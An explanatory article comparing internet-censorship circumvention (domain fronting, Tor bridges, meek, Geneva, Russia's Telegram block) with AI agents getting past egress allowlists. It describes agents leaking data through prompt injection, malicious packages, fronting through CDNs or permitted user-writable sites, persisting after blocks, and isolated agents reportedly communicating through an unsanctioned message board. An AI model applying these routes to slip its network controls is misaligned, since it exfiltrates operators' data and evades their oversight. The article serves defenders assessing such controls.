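# What internet censorship evasion teaches about AI agents slipping past egress allowlists

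## What is an egress allowlist, and why compare it with a national firewall?

An egress allowlist is a list of the only outside destinations that a computer system may contact. Egress means outgoing traffic, and a filter at the edge of the system blocks connections to any destination not on the list. Companies have long used these lists for servers that hold sensitive data. They now also use them for AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a shell (a program for typed commands), a browser or a package installer. The operator, whoever runs the agent, sets its network rules and usually enforces them with an egress proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through.

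Operators mainly want to prevent exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system against its owner's wishes. Public evidence on how well allowlists do this against agents is recent and fairly thin. Some states face a similar problem when they filter internet traffic at their borders and people inside try to get past the filter. Researchers have spent two decades documenting what worked for each side. They call the filtering body the censor, and getting past it circumvention. Both kinds of filter often have to judge a connection from the outside, and the connections use the same protocols.

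### Why agents have network access at all

Agents need network access for a good deal of their work, so the simplest protection, giving them none, is often impractical. Software projects depend on libraries that developers publish in online registries, and an agent that cannot fetch them often cannot build or test the code it has written. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) examined Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found that the official solutions to 36 of them need at least one outside domain. Together, those solutions use 30 different domains.

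One way around the problem is to download what the agent will need before it starts. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has internet access while a setup script installs what the project needs, then loses it by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the system also deletes passwords and other configured secrets before the agent starts. This works when someone knows beforehand what the task will require.

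Another way is to ask a person about each risky action. *Beyond permission prompts*, by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns that this causes "approval fatigue", in which users who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's answer was a sandbox, an enclosed environment with permitted files and destinations fixed in advance, which cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure measures convenience, but it also means that most of the actions a person used to review now go ahead with only the sandbox to limit them.

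### Three sources of unwanted traffic

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or the notes that come with software. A language model receives its operator's instructions and this material as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction from the operator. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site where developers host code. The bug report includes a command that supposedly reproduces the error. When Codex runs it, the command sends the description of the latest code change to the attacker's server.

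A package from a registry can contain malicious code that runs as soon as the agent installs it, with whatever access the agent has, even if the model behaves as intended. Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't stop such code once it is running, which is one reason to enforce the allowlist outside the model. In Claude Code, the operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, so according to Anthropic the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

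An agent can also leak data without an attacker, just by pursuing its task. Anthropic lists "model error" beside prompt injection in its threat model for Claude Code, and GitHub cites "surprising behavior" as well as malicious instructions as reasons for putting its Copilot agent behind a firewall. For instance, an agent stuck on an error might upload a confidential log to a public log-analysis service because that is a sensible way to find the error. An agent may also keep trying after a connection is refused. The agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested hardly ever gave up early when a policy blocked them.

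The comparison with censorship depends partly on whether the agent has a helper outside the network. Someone who plants an instruction or a malicious package has usually prepared a place to receive the data. An agent acting on its own has no such helper and must use services that already exist, though it may know many of them.

### What a filter can read in one web request

Suppose an agent needs a library from a package registry at registry.example. Downloading it involves several exchanges, and each exposes different information to a filter along the way.

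The program first looks up the name's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted, so a national filter on the path can read the name and suppress the answer or substitute a false one. An egress proxy often does the lookup itself. As Anthropic describes it, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct route to the network. It passes the name to the proxy, which checks the name against the allowlist before looking up the address. The proxy refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the operator's own machine, because a listed name could otherwise give access to internal services. OpenAI calls a similar check in Codex "best-effort", because a domain's owner can change the address between the check and the connection.

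Next, the connection opens. A filter on the path can always read the destination address, since the network needs it to deliver the traffic. But the address often doesn't identify a particular site, because many popular sites use a content delivery network (CDN), a set of shared servers that deliver many unrelated customers' websites from the same addresses. A censor who blocks one of those addresses blocks every site served from it. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) calls this overblocking; another common term for the lost legitimate use is collateral damage.

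The program then sets up encryption with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Its opening message usually includes the unencrypted name of the site it is contacting, because a shared server needs the name to choose which customer's certificate to present. This field, called the server name indication (SNI), is the most precise clue available to a filter on the path that cannot decrypt the traffic. A proxy gets the name slightly earlier, in the program's request for an encrypted tunnel to a given host. A tunnel carries one kind of traffic inside another, permitted kind. The program under suspicion supplies the name, whichever of these the filter checks.

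Everything after that is encrypted: the exact page, whether the program is fetching or submitting data, any passwords, the content, and the host name again. A filter outside the encryption can measure how much data flows in each direction and when, but it cannot distinguish a bug report from a customer list of the same size. This limits which rules an operator can usefully write. OpenAI lets operators restrict Codex to request methods that fetch rather than submit, and GitHub lets them allow a single folder of a website. Both the method and the folder are encrypted, so a proxy can enforce these rules on encrypted traffic only by decrypting it. Even then, a fetch-only rule reduces but doesn't eliminate the data a program can send out, because the server receives the text of every web address the program requests.

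The CDN's server decrypts the request, reads the host name inside, and returns that customer's page. The filter, however, let the request through based on the host name outside the encryption. The two names normally match, but a filter that does not decrypt requests cannot detect when they differ. People evading national firewalls used this gap in a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that code inside Claude Code's sandbox could do the same.

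The usual remedy is TLS inspection. The proxy ends the encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a new encrypted connection to the destination. Programs will normally accept this only if the machine trusts the proxy's certificate. An operator controls the agent's machine and can install the certificate by configuring it, though Anthropic cautions that managing certificates adds complexity. A state would have to get its certificate onto millions of privately owned phones and computers.

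### How current products set their lists

On a developer's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When the developer turns it on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks for permission the first time a command needs a new host. The developer can grant permission for the session or permanently. In automatic mode, a second AI model, used as a classifier, decides whether to allow new hosts instead. A stricter setting blocks every host not on the list without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that, by default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. It also acknowledges that the sandbox covers only shell commands, so the list doesn't apply to the agent's built-in web-fetching tool or the local helper programs that connect it to other services.

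The hosted version instead has four levels of network access, which Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists as None, Trusted, Full and Custom. Trusted, the default, allows access to a long published list of code-hosting sites, package registries, cloud platforms and monitoring services. Even under None, the agent can reach Anthropic's own service, where the model runs. Any connectors that the user has enabled for outside applications also still work, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and is not checked against the list. A transitive path is an arrangement like this, in which a permitted service can reach a destination that the list leaves out.

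Davidovich and colleagues adapted the Trusted list for their benchmark, and their 205-entry version is an example of a general-purpose developer allowlist. The proxy returns a bare error code for requests to any other domain, and a firewall rule rejects traffic that tries to bypass the proxy. The design follows boundary protection, a family of controls in the US government's security catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. Only 9 of the 30 outside domains in the official solutions were on the list, and the team left off the other 21 to avoid tailoring the list to the test. The benchmark measures how much the restrictions reduce performance, not whether they keep data in.

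The breadth of the entries matters here at least as much as their number. Anthropic points out that the agent can send data to any domain on its allowlist. Some of the 205 entries are single hosts with a narrow function. Others are user-writable platforms, where ordinary users can store or publish content that others can read, and some are wildcards that admit every subdomain of a large cloud provider. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, warns its customers about a much narrower wildcard, one that covers a single region of a storage service. It says that such an entry "opens egress to every bucket in the region" (a bucket is one customer's storage area), which gives a prompt-injected agent a way to send data out.

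OpenAI's Codex cloud agents have no internet access until somebody turns it on for their environment. The operator then chooses between an empty allowlist, a preset called "Common dependencies", and no restriction. The preset in OpenAI's documentation has 71 domains, a third as many as the benchmark's list, though the counts are hard to compare because one entry can cover many hosts. When Codex runs on a developer's own machine, the network is also off by default. Turning it on gives unrestricted access unless the developer enables a separate proxy feature, which blocks every outside destination that lacks an explicit allow rule.

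In May, OpenAI (2026) described a policy its own staff use instead of relying on the preset alone. The policy allows expected destinations, always blocks a few others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample configuration lists two allowed entries, a Microsoft login host and OpenAI's own domains, and denies a public text-sharing site by name.

Other vendors fall between these positions. GitHub turns on both a firewall and a recommended allowlist for Copilot by default, but concedes that "sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall". Cursor blocks network access for sandboxed commands unless the settings allow it. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a product that runs agents in isolated environments. The product blocks web traffic unless a rule explicitly allows it, and blocks all other protocols, including direct DNS lookups, which also send messages out. An operator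 who says that an agent "has an allowlist" may therefore mean an empty list with a person approving or refusing each request, or a couple of hundred entries that nobody in the organisation chose.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with national firewalls is technical and implies no moral likeness between citizens and agents, or between censors and operators. A citizen who gets past a censor may be exercising a basic right to read or speak, while an operator who restricts an agent is typically protecting data that the operator or its customers own. The mechanics still overlap. Wendzel and colleagues count companies and other private organisations among the bodies that filter the internet, and their classification of censorship systems covers small firms as well as governments.

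| | National firewall | Agent's egress allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The censor, a state body | The operator |
| Whose traffic the filter checks | A citizen's, perhaps from a circumvention tool | An agent's, or that of malicious code the agent runs |
| Where the filter sits | The network perimeter, between the national network and the public internet | An egress proxy at the edge of the sandbox |
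| Usual starting rule | Allow whatever is not on a blocklist | Refuse whatever is not on the allowlist |
| What the filter should stop | Largely forbidden material coming in | Largely private data going out |
| Outside helper, who receives or forwards hidden traffic | Volunteers or companies that run relay servers abroad | An attacker's server or account, or nobody |
| Cost of blocking too much | Lost commerce | Lost productivity |
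| Cost of blocking too little | Citizens reach what the state forbids | Exfiltration |
| Control over the user's device | Usually little | Usually complete |

The two rows on cost are the strongest reason for the comparison. In one model that Wendzel and colleagues summarise, a censor classifies traffic, estimates the collateral damage of blocking it, and uses both to decide whether to block it. Wendzel and colleagues also count the expense of equipment and staff, and the loss of public trust. An operator makes the same kind of calculation on a smaller scale. Removing a code-hosting site from the allowlist would close a possible way out for data, but it would also stop every task that needs code from that site.

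The comparison is weaker in other respects, mostly to the operator's advantage. An operator can keep secrets out of the agent's environment, decrypt its traffic, and cut the allowlist to a handful of hosts for a single job. A state that has to keep a whole economy connected can do little of this. But an operator may find it harder to separate unwanted requests from legitimate ones, because an agent can make both from the same process, with the same credentials, during the same task. That problem is less common at a national border, where a citizen's circumvention tool is a separate program whose traffic a censor can try to recognise.

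## What did successful evasion of national firewalls depend on?

Circumvention that lasted usually met three conditions. The traffic blended in with traffic the censor did not want to block, someone outside the country received it and passed it on, and users heard about working routes faster than the censor could close them. An agent behind an egress allowlist is in a different position on all three, usually a weaker one, with important exceptions.

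### Cover, and what it costs to block it

A censor can stop all circumvention by cutting the country off from the internet, and some governments do so for short periods. *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship* (Fifield, 2017) cites an estimate that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries during 2015 and 2016 cost $2.4 billion in lost output. It argues that circumvention is generally possible only because censors want to avoid such losses.

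On this account, collateral damage deters a censor only if it hurts the censor's own interests. Blocking a hundred unrelated websites may matter a great deal if officials and professionals rely on them, but hardly at all if nobody in the country reads them. For example, the usual explanation for why China had never blocked GitHub for more than a few days is that programmers depend on it.

The result is a simple rule. A censor should block a route when the harm it expects from evasion exceeds the collateral damage:

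E × h > L × v

Here E is the number of evasions the censor expects on the route, h is the harm from each, L is the number of legitimate uses a block would stop, and v is the value of each.

In a hypothetical case, a service has 10,000 legitimate uses worth 1 unit each and 10 evasive uses that each do the censor 100 units of harm. Blocking the service would prevent 1,000 units of harm but destroy 10,000 units of value, so a state leaves it open. Blocking would be worthwhile only if the state expected more than 100 evasions. If an operator faces the same 10 evasions but needs only 50 of the legitimate uses, blocking the service loses 50 units of value and still prevents 1,000 units of harm. Even a single evasion would do the operator twice as much harm as losing the service.

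A censor can also try to block only the evasions. A filter that catches eight of the ten prevents a loss of 800 for the state, so it is worth running only if it wrongly blocks fewer than 800 of the 10,000 legitimate uses, or 8%. Circumvention tools try to push the error rate above that by making their traffic look ordinary. The operator with 50 uses doesn't need to tell evasions from legitimate traffic, because it would lose less by closing the route outright than by using any filter that misses two evasions in ten.

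An operator may also do better to leave a route open. If the service is a package registry and the project can't be built without it, each of the 50 uses might be worth 30. Unless the operator could get the packages another way, closing the route would lose it 1,500, so it would leave the route open, as the state does. The harm per evasion also differs between states and operators. A state loses little when one more citizen reads a banned article, so it can tolerate a filter that leaks. An operator could suffer most of the possible harm from a single leaked copy of a customer database.

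Traffic to an unfamiliar server may get through a national blocklist because the censor hasn't blocked that server yet. Behind an allowlist, an agent has to find cover among the entries already on the list, which the operator chose or at least accepted. In both settings, the cover also depends on the company that provides it. Google, for example, withdrew domain fronting in 2018, as Psiphon's *Why You Don't Need Google's Domain Fronting* describes.

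### A helper on the other side

Once a censor has blocked a website's address, a user has to contact another address that will forward the request. That is why, according to Fifield, almost all circumvention needs a collaborator outside the firewall. The collaborator may be a friend with a server, a volunteer, or a company selling access to a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a customer's traffic and sends it to a server elsewhere. The censor then has to find and block these relays as well as the forbidden sites.

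An outside attacker can help an agent exfiltrate data more easily than a helper can give someone access to banned news. The news reader needs a relay that fetches pages and returns them for as long as they are reading. Stolen data only has to travel one way, perhaps once. The agent could post it on a public page of a permitted site for the attacker to read, without the site owner's knowledge or agreement. The shortage of willing helpers that limited censorship circumvention therefore protects an agent's operator less than it protected a censor.

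### Spreading word of working routes

A censor can pose as a user, so any method of giving users relay addresses can also give them to the censor. Tor tried to limit this with secret relays, which it calls bridges. Its database gave each person who asked only a few bridge addresses, and the same few if they asked again. But Fifield reports that by 2011, China's firewall had collected the addresses of the bridges that Tor handed out through its website and by email.

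Evasion became harder as a tool grew popular. Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues (2016) recount in *SoK* that VPN Gate, a relay service launched in March 2013, attracted more than 5,000 users in China and was inaccessible there within three days. Censors then copied its list of relays more than once a day to keep their blocklist current. Later that year, Lantern, another circumvention tool, grew from 200 Chinese users to 10,000 in two weeks, and the firewall blocked it soon afterwards.

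Tools with few users evaded blocking more easily. Bridges that people passed on by word of mouth kept working for a while after China had blocked the ones in Tor's database. Fifield writes that even a fundamentally broken system will get past most censors if only a few people use it. Another approach was to make relays disposable. Fifield's Snowflake uses temporary relays that volunteers can run by visiting a web page, and it works as long as new ones appear faster than the censor finds them.

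The finding about small numbers is the worrying one for operators, because a lone agent resembles the cases that censors missed or ignored. It doesn't have to tell anyone about a route and may need it only once. Agents in a fleet can also share what they learn. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Copies of the same model may also have the same idea independently.

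In other respects the race favours the operator. New relay addresses are useless to an agent if none of them is on the allowlist. The proxy can log every destination, so the operator can discover a route without posing as a user, then close that destination to the whole fleet with one change to the list. This only helps if a person or program examines the log soon enough.

### Russia's attempt to block Telegram in 2018

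All three conditions held when Russia tried to block Telegram, then the country's most popular messaging app. The security service had demanded keys to users' messages, and the company said it could not provide them. A Moscow court ordered the block on 13 April 2018, and Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, began enforcing it three days later.

Telegram kept moving its service to new addresses on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Roskomnadzor responded by blocking whole ranges of them. *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021), which draws on interviews with 23 Russian technical experts, internet providers, journalists and activists, reports that Roskomnadzor blocked 18 million addresses in all. The engineer Leonid Evdokimov calculated that Telegram was using 18 of the three million blocked Amazon addresses.

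Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists the faults that followed, which affected airline ticketing, smart televisions, online games and dental scanners that had to check their licences over the internet. Google's test for telling people from bots stopped working on many sites, including that of the Russian Association of Motor Insurers. The association's online sales fell to about a quarter of the usual number on 23 April. Meduza could not confirm that the blocking caused each fault, and Roskomnadzor denied responsibility, but the reports began after the blocking did. Roskomnadzor's hotline received more than 46,000 complaints.

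Telegram stayed available to most Russians, according to its founder, Pavel Durov. Fortune (2018) reported that Durov also offered to pay people who ran relays for the app and promised to spend millions of dollars on the effort. Ermoshina and Musiani cite a count of 900,000 downloads in under four days for one Telegram bot that supplied relays. Evasion also succeeded partly because some small internet providers refused to enforce the block or only pretended to.

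Telegram's Russian audience doubled during the ban, according to the company's own statistics. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020 without conceding defeat. It cited Durov's "stated readiness to counter terrorism and extremism", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Unblocks’ Telegram Messenger in Surprise Reversal* (2020).

The cost model fits this episode only partly. A regulator that weighed the damage to Russian business would probably have left Amazon's and Google's addresses alone. Roskomnadzor blocked them anyway, perhaps because shops and insurers bore most of the loss. The block still failed, because Telegram had moved to new addresses. The left side of the rule should therefore count only the harm a block would prevent. An operator who takes a site off an allowlist is better placed, because the agent can't reach that site by trying a new address, though it may still get there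 through another permitted service.

Russia has since tried again to block Telegram, with better equipment. Under a 2019 law, every internet provider has inspection devices that only Roskomnadzor controls. Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026) explains that these can recognise a messaging app by its traffic pattern, so changing addresses no longer hides it. In early April 2026, Telegram's availability without a VPN fell to 5%, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. Yet the app had lost only about 1.5% of its users in the first quarter and still had more than 94 million. Meduza (2026) reported Durov's claim that 65 million Russians were using it daily through VPNs.

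These figures differ in source and in what they measure, but they all indicate that the new devices blocked the direct route and that many users then turned to outside helpers. According to the policy institute CEPA, blocked services lose more users the longer a block lasts, though millions stay. The decline isn't steady, however. In October the Russian technology site CNews (2026) reported that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones was growing for the first time since Russia blocked it.

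### The attacks that censors actually used

Researchers who design circumvention tools have to guess what censors will do, and for years they often guessed wrong. Tschantz and colleagues listed the attacks considered in each of 55 documents that described or evaluated circumvention tools, then compared them with evidence of real blocking. That evidence came from 31 measurement studies and Tor's public records (747 blog posts and 13,337 bug-tracker reports from December 2007 to March 2015).

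Researchers concentrated on how a tool's traffic looked while people used it, such as whether the sizes and timing of its messages matched those of a real video call. Censors mostly acted earlier, by blocking websites about a tool, collecting relay addresses, or looking for a telltale detail in the opening messages of a connection. In 2011, for instance, Iran recognised Tor by the unusual lifetime of its security certificates. Tor switched to a less unusual but still fixed lifetime, and Iran took about a year and a half to recognise the new one.

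Real censors also preferred methods that needed few resources, such as watching passing traffic or connecting to a suspected relay to see how it responded. Tschantz and colleagues classified 37 attacks from research papers. Five required the censor to alter passing traffic, and they found no real censor doing this. Censors chose tests that would let forbidden traffic through if something went wrong, whereas many of the researchers' tests would have blocked innocent traffic.

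This evidence is about a decade old and relies heavily on Tor, which documented its troubles better than other projects did. Some censors have become more sophisticated since. Censors avoided methods that needed a lot of computation or caused many false alarms, because a national filter has to keep up with an entire country's traffic and can't block too much of it by mistake. Fifield notes that company networks often differ in how much computation they can use on each connection and how much overblocking they will tolerate. A method that censors avoided might therefore work well in an operator's proxy for agents.

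The same finding should lower confidence in any allowlist that nobody has seriously attacked. Many circumvention tools survived because the censor hadn't yet tried to block them, and Tschantz and colleagues say researchers did not understand how quickly censors react. A filter may likewise look effective because the agents behind it haven't yet had a reason to test it.

### What automated search changed

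For a long time, researchers had to work out by hand how a particular filter behaved, design a way past it, and start again when the censor updated it. Levin (2020) describes this in *Combatting nation-state censorship* as a losing race, because the research took much longer than the updates.

*Geneva* (Bock, Hughey and colleagues, 2019) automated the search for evasion strategies with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The program begins with a set of candidate strategies, each a small change to how a computer sends or receives data. It tries them against the filter, keeps the most successful, and varies and combines them for the next round. The team gave it no description of how the filter worked.

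In the laboratory, Geneva rediscovered 30 of 36 previously published strategies within hours. The other six needed operations that the team had not given it. Geneva also found new strategies against real filters in China, India and Kazakhstan, including some of a kind that earlier work had judged ineffective. According to Lantern's summary of the research, Geneva succeeded against China's firewall in 23 of 27 live runs, each lasting four to eight hours.

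These strategies are the main exception to the need for an outside helper, because they work on the user's computer alone. They exploit differences between how the filter and the destination interpret a connection. Later, *SymTCP* (2020) automated the search for such differences, *Come as You Are* (2020) moved the evasion to the website's server so that users needed no special software, and *GET /out* (2022) extended the search to the contents of web requests, according to Lantern's list of related papers.

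Geneva's specific discoveries probably matter little for egress proxies. Much of China's filtering equipment examines copies of the traffic from beside the connection, so the filter and the destination can interpret the same traffic differently. An egress proxy takes part in the connection and opens its own to the destination, which leaves less to exploit. But Geneva also got past Kazakhstan's filter, which intercepted encrypted connections. Strategies transferred badly between countries. Lantern notes that some that usually worked in China failed completely in Kazakhstan. Each filter therefore needed its own search.

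More generally, finding a way past a filter can take little effort when every attempt gets a quick and unambiguous answer. Agents often get such answers, as with the error codes in Davidovich and colleagues' benchmark. An agent can also read documentation and reason about why an attempt failed, whereas Geneva could only score the result. But searching produces many failures. At a national border they are hard to spot among the failed connections of millions of people, while a run of refusals should be easy to see in the log of one agent's proxy.

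### Evaders' resources compared with an agent's

The organisations that fought national firewalls had little money. *CensorLess* (Kang, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) calls funding a common hurdle for circumvention providers and cites one server bill of $11,152.72 that Tor paid for February 2018. Opponents could also drive up costs deliberately. In 2015, attackers working for China's censors flooded GreatFire, an anti-censorship site, with traffic, and its hosting bill reached $30,000 a day. The organisations were also short of people. Despite public appeals, Tor never had more than a few thousand bridges in the period Fifield covers.

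These projects got feedback slowly. Fifield explains that to test a design properly, developers had to build it, release it and attract enough users for a censor to notice. Tor depended mostly on users inside the country to find out what a censor had changed. Psiphon dealt with this uncertainty by maintaining many protocols and disguises, so that losing one would not disconnect everybody. That approach takes years of engineering and a staff to keep it running.

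A fleet of agents has hardly any of these problems. The operator pays for the computing. Each attempt takes seconds and gives an immediate result, and many agents can try different things in parallel. They don't have to recruit volunteers abroad or get a million people to install an update. Agents can therefore test methods and learn from the results much faster than the teams behind Tor, Psiphon or Lantern could.

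Tor's developers worked outside the reach of the governments they opposed, so a censor could block their relays but could not stop them from building more. AI agents are much worse off in this respect, because an operator can stop one at any moment, erase what it has stored locally, and start the next one with a shorter allowlist. The circumvention projects also existed to defeat censorship and worked at it for years, whereas a blocked agent is usually trying to get a software library or the answer to a question. It may stop looking for a way past the filter if the operator supplies what it needs.

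## What happened when evaders hid behind shared CDNs?

For several years, domain fronting let people in censored countries reach blocked services through the shared servers of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Censors mostly left it alone because stopping it meant blocking sites they wanted to keep accessible. It declined when the companies stopped allowing it.

### Two names in one request

In a fronted request, the filter checks the unencrypted domain name, while the CDN routes by the encrypted one. The request never reaches the permitted site, and the site's owner may never know about it. Fifield, Lan and colleagues explained in *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (2015) that a censor who can't tell these requests from ordinary visits to the permitted site has to allow both or block both.

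Many CDNs had finished with the announced name by the time they read the inner one, and never compared the two.

A CDN forwards requests only to its own customers, which limits what fronting can reach. A circumvention project therefore had to open an account, put a relay behind the CDN and pay for all the traffic. The relay could then fetch anything on the internet. Unlike Tor's secret bridges, it didn't depend on a hidden address. A censor could know the CDN's address, the relay's name and the fact that people were using it, and still have no easy way to block it without also blocking other sites on the CDN.

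Domain fronting depended on the censor being unable to decrypt the traffic. Fifield and colleagues point out that anyone who can decrypt it can detect fronting by reading the domain name inside.

### What meek achieved and what it cost

The first widely used tool of this kind was GoAgent, which ran on Google's cloud. In a May 2013 survey of circumvention users in China, 35% had used it in the previous month, more than had used paid VPNs. In June 2014, China blocked every Google service, and GoAgent stopped working for many people. Fifield and colleagues could not tell whether China was aiming at GoAgent, but the block showed that China was willing to lose all of Google, which many people had thought too valuable to block for long.

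Tor's version, called meek, reached ordinary users in October 2014 as an option in Tor Browser. It could run through Google, Amazon or Microsoft, so losing one would not disconnect everyone. By May 2015, nearly 4,000 people were using it at any moment. A large download took about three times as long with meek as it did over Tor without it.

Meek's monthly bill for the three clouds rose from about $200 in October 2014 to almost $1,900 in April 2015, including an estimate for Microsoft's share, which a research grant covered. From May 2015, the project slowed the service to discourage use. When it relaxed the limits in January 2016, the number of simultaneous users briefly reached 15,000 before settling at around 10,000. For much of its life, cost limited meek more than censorship did. By early 2017, meek had cost more than $52,000.

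The first apparent attempt to block it came on 29 January 2016, when China blocked the address of one of Microsoft's CDN servers. This also made thousands of unrelated site names unreachable. The block lasted about four days, until the server's address changed.

Makers of company firewalls found a more precise test that year. The opening message of an encrypted connection varies slightly between programs, and meek copied the one sent by a particular version of Firefox. One firewall blocked a connection only if it combined that message with one of the three site names that meek announced. By then that version made up only 0.38% of desktop browsers, so the rule affected few genuine visitors. Either clue alone would also have matched a good deal of innocent traffic.

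### Signal and the withdrawals of 2018

The encrypted messaging app Signal turned to fronting when Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates blocked its servers. *A letter from Amazon*, by Signal's founder (moxie0, 2018), recounts that the app sent its traffic in those countries through Google's cloud, so blocking Signal would have meant blocking google.com too. None of the four countries did that, and Signal worked there for about a year and a half without users having to change any settings.

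Domain fronting through Google never worked in Iran, because Google refused such requests based on its reading of US sanctions law. In early 2018, policy organisations pressed Google to change its position. According to moxie0, the campaign backfired because it drew the attention of Google's leadership to domain fronting, and people inside the company began to ask whether it should give cover to services that whole countries wanted to block. A month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that fronting would stop working.

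Tor's developers noticed on 13 April 2018 that Google had ended domain fronting. Google's public explanation was purely technical. In a statement quoted in CircleID's *Google Ends Domain Fronting Used by Censorship Tools* (2018), Google said fronting had never been a supported feature and had worked only "because of a quirk of our software stack", which a planned update had removed.

Signal then prepared to move to CloudFront, Amazon's CDN, and to announce the name of Souq.com, a shopping site that Amazon owned. Signal develops its code in public, so Amazon soon learned of the plan. Amazon threatened to suspend Signal's account for using another owner's domain to "masquerade as another entity". moxie0 disputed this reading of Amazon's terms, arguing that Signal used only its own certificate and did not falsify where its traffic came from.

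Within days, Amazon went further and announced a check across its whole CDN. AWS's *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests* describes how CloudFront checks that the account that owns the connection's certificate also owns the requested site. Browsers can still use one connection for two of a customer's own names, as they routinely do. Amazon argued that malware used mismatched names to evade filters, and that no customer wants a stranger posing as its domain.

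Another motive for ending domain fronting was fear of how censors would respond. According to Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Rubio Ask Google And Amazon To Bring Back Domain Fronting* (2018), both companies said that fronting might provoke much broader blocking by countries trying to stop it. They had good reason to worry, since Russia began blocking millions of their IP addresses in April 2018 while trying to block Telegram.

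The withdrawals drew strong objections. Access Now's *Message to Google and Amazon on domain fronting* listed about a dozen tools that relied on the technique at least in part. The digital rights group argued that only companies of this size could stand up to a repressive government, and that they owed help to the people they were cutting off. In July, US senators Ron Wyden and Marco Rubio asked both companies to reconsider, CyberScoop reported.

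In *Amazon is killing domain fronting too*, a message to a Tor mailing list, Yawning Angel (2018) thought it natural for companies to avoid this kind of abuse. Yawning Angel also argued that any organisation with enough bandwidth, not just a CDN, could provide the cover if it was willing to have its own site blocked as a result.

Few organisations would be willing to risk being blocked for hosting an evader. The simple model of blocking counts only the censor's losses, but the company that owns the servers might lose a whole country's business by keeping a customer such as meek, whose bills for all of 2016 came to about $26,000 across three providers. A threat to block the company can therefore work even when the censor would lose too much by carrying it out. Fifield and colleagues foresaw in 2015 that a censor might put this kind of pressure on a provider.

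Cloudflare, another CDN, had already begun requiring matching names that year, after a Wall Street Journal article about fronting quoted its chief executive.

### Abuse by state hackers, and Microsoft's slow exit

The complaint about malware was well founded. Dunwoody (2017), in *APT29 Domain Fronting With TOR*, reported that the Russian state hacking group APT29 had been using fronting for at least two years. After breaking into an organisation, the group installed Tor and meek on a computer there for hidden remote access. The traffic looked to the victim's network monitors like ordinary encrypted visits to Google. The group needed little research of its own because it used software that Tor's developers had published for people in censored countries.

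APT29 also damaged the public service. In May 2016, Google suspended the account that ran meek on its cloud and never explained why. Citing unofficial sources, Fifield (2016), in *meek-google suspension*, attributed the suspension to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers, that had been receiving commands through meek. The supposed botnet later turned out to be APT29, which had been using Tor's public relay at the project's expense.

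Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not name APT29 in their public explanations, so its influence on their decisions is partly inferred. The link is clearest for Microsoft. Its *Securing our approach to domain fronting within Azure* (2021) thanked two employees whose research had shaped the new policy. One of them, Nick Carr, had presented the APT29 findings with Dunwoody at a security conference in 2016.

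Other attackers used fronting too. MITRE's *Proxy* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the SMOKEDHAM malware and APT29 as users of the method, along with two toolkits that support it. One toolkit, Cobalt Strike, is used by both security testers and criminals. A BlackBerry study found fronting enabled in about 3.5% of the Cobalt Strike implants it examined. Evidently only a minority of attackers used fronting, though they included some of the most capable.

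Microsoft acknowledged in March 2021 that fronting supported "free and open communication", but decided to end it because criminals and other attackers were abusing it. Some had set up their own Azure services to do so. Ending it took almost three years. Microsoft blocked fronting for new CDN resources in November 2022 and gave existing customers a year to prepare, then moved the deadline twice. *Prohibiting Domain Fronting with Azure Front Door and Azure CDN Standard* (JessieJia, 2023) gave the final date as 22 January 2024, with up to two more weeks for the change to reach every server.

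At first, Microsoft rejected any request whose two names differed. Partly because of customer feedback, Microsoft's *General availability* (2023) announced in September that it would accept a mismatch when both names belonged to the same subscription. Like Amazon, Microsoft then checked who owned the names instead of requiring them to be identical. A company that writes such a check for its own proxy will probably face the same complication, because some legitimate software reuses one connection for several related sites.

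### A test of 30 CDNs in 2023

Five years after Google and Amazon acted against domain fronting, Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas (2023), in *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting*, tested how many other providers had done the same. Earlier tests had required an account with each CDN, but this team used websites already hosted on the CDNs. From ten days of DNS records in March 2023, they identified 124,585 site names on 38 CDNs and found suitable files to request on 30 of those CDNs.

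The test used pairs of unrelated sites on the same CDN. The team fetched a file normally from one site, then requested it again while announcing the other site's name, and checked whether they received an identical copy. They also confirmed that the second site didn't offer the same file. To avoid false alarms, they excluded pairs that seemed to have the same owner, since a CDN might deliberately allow such requests between them.

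Fronting worked on 22 of the 30 CDNs. On 16 of those, it worked with every site the team tried, and on the other six it worked with only some sites. The remaining eight CDNs, including CloudFront and Cloudflare, refused every attempt.

In three of the six mixed cases, the result depended on which of the CDN's servers answered. CDN operators told the team that some CDNs protected only new customers by default. The team also suspected that some CDNs decrypt traffic on one system and route requests on another, so comparing the names would take a lot of work. Anyone running an egress allowlist therefore can't assume that a CDN's stated policy covers every site on its network.

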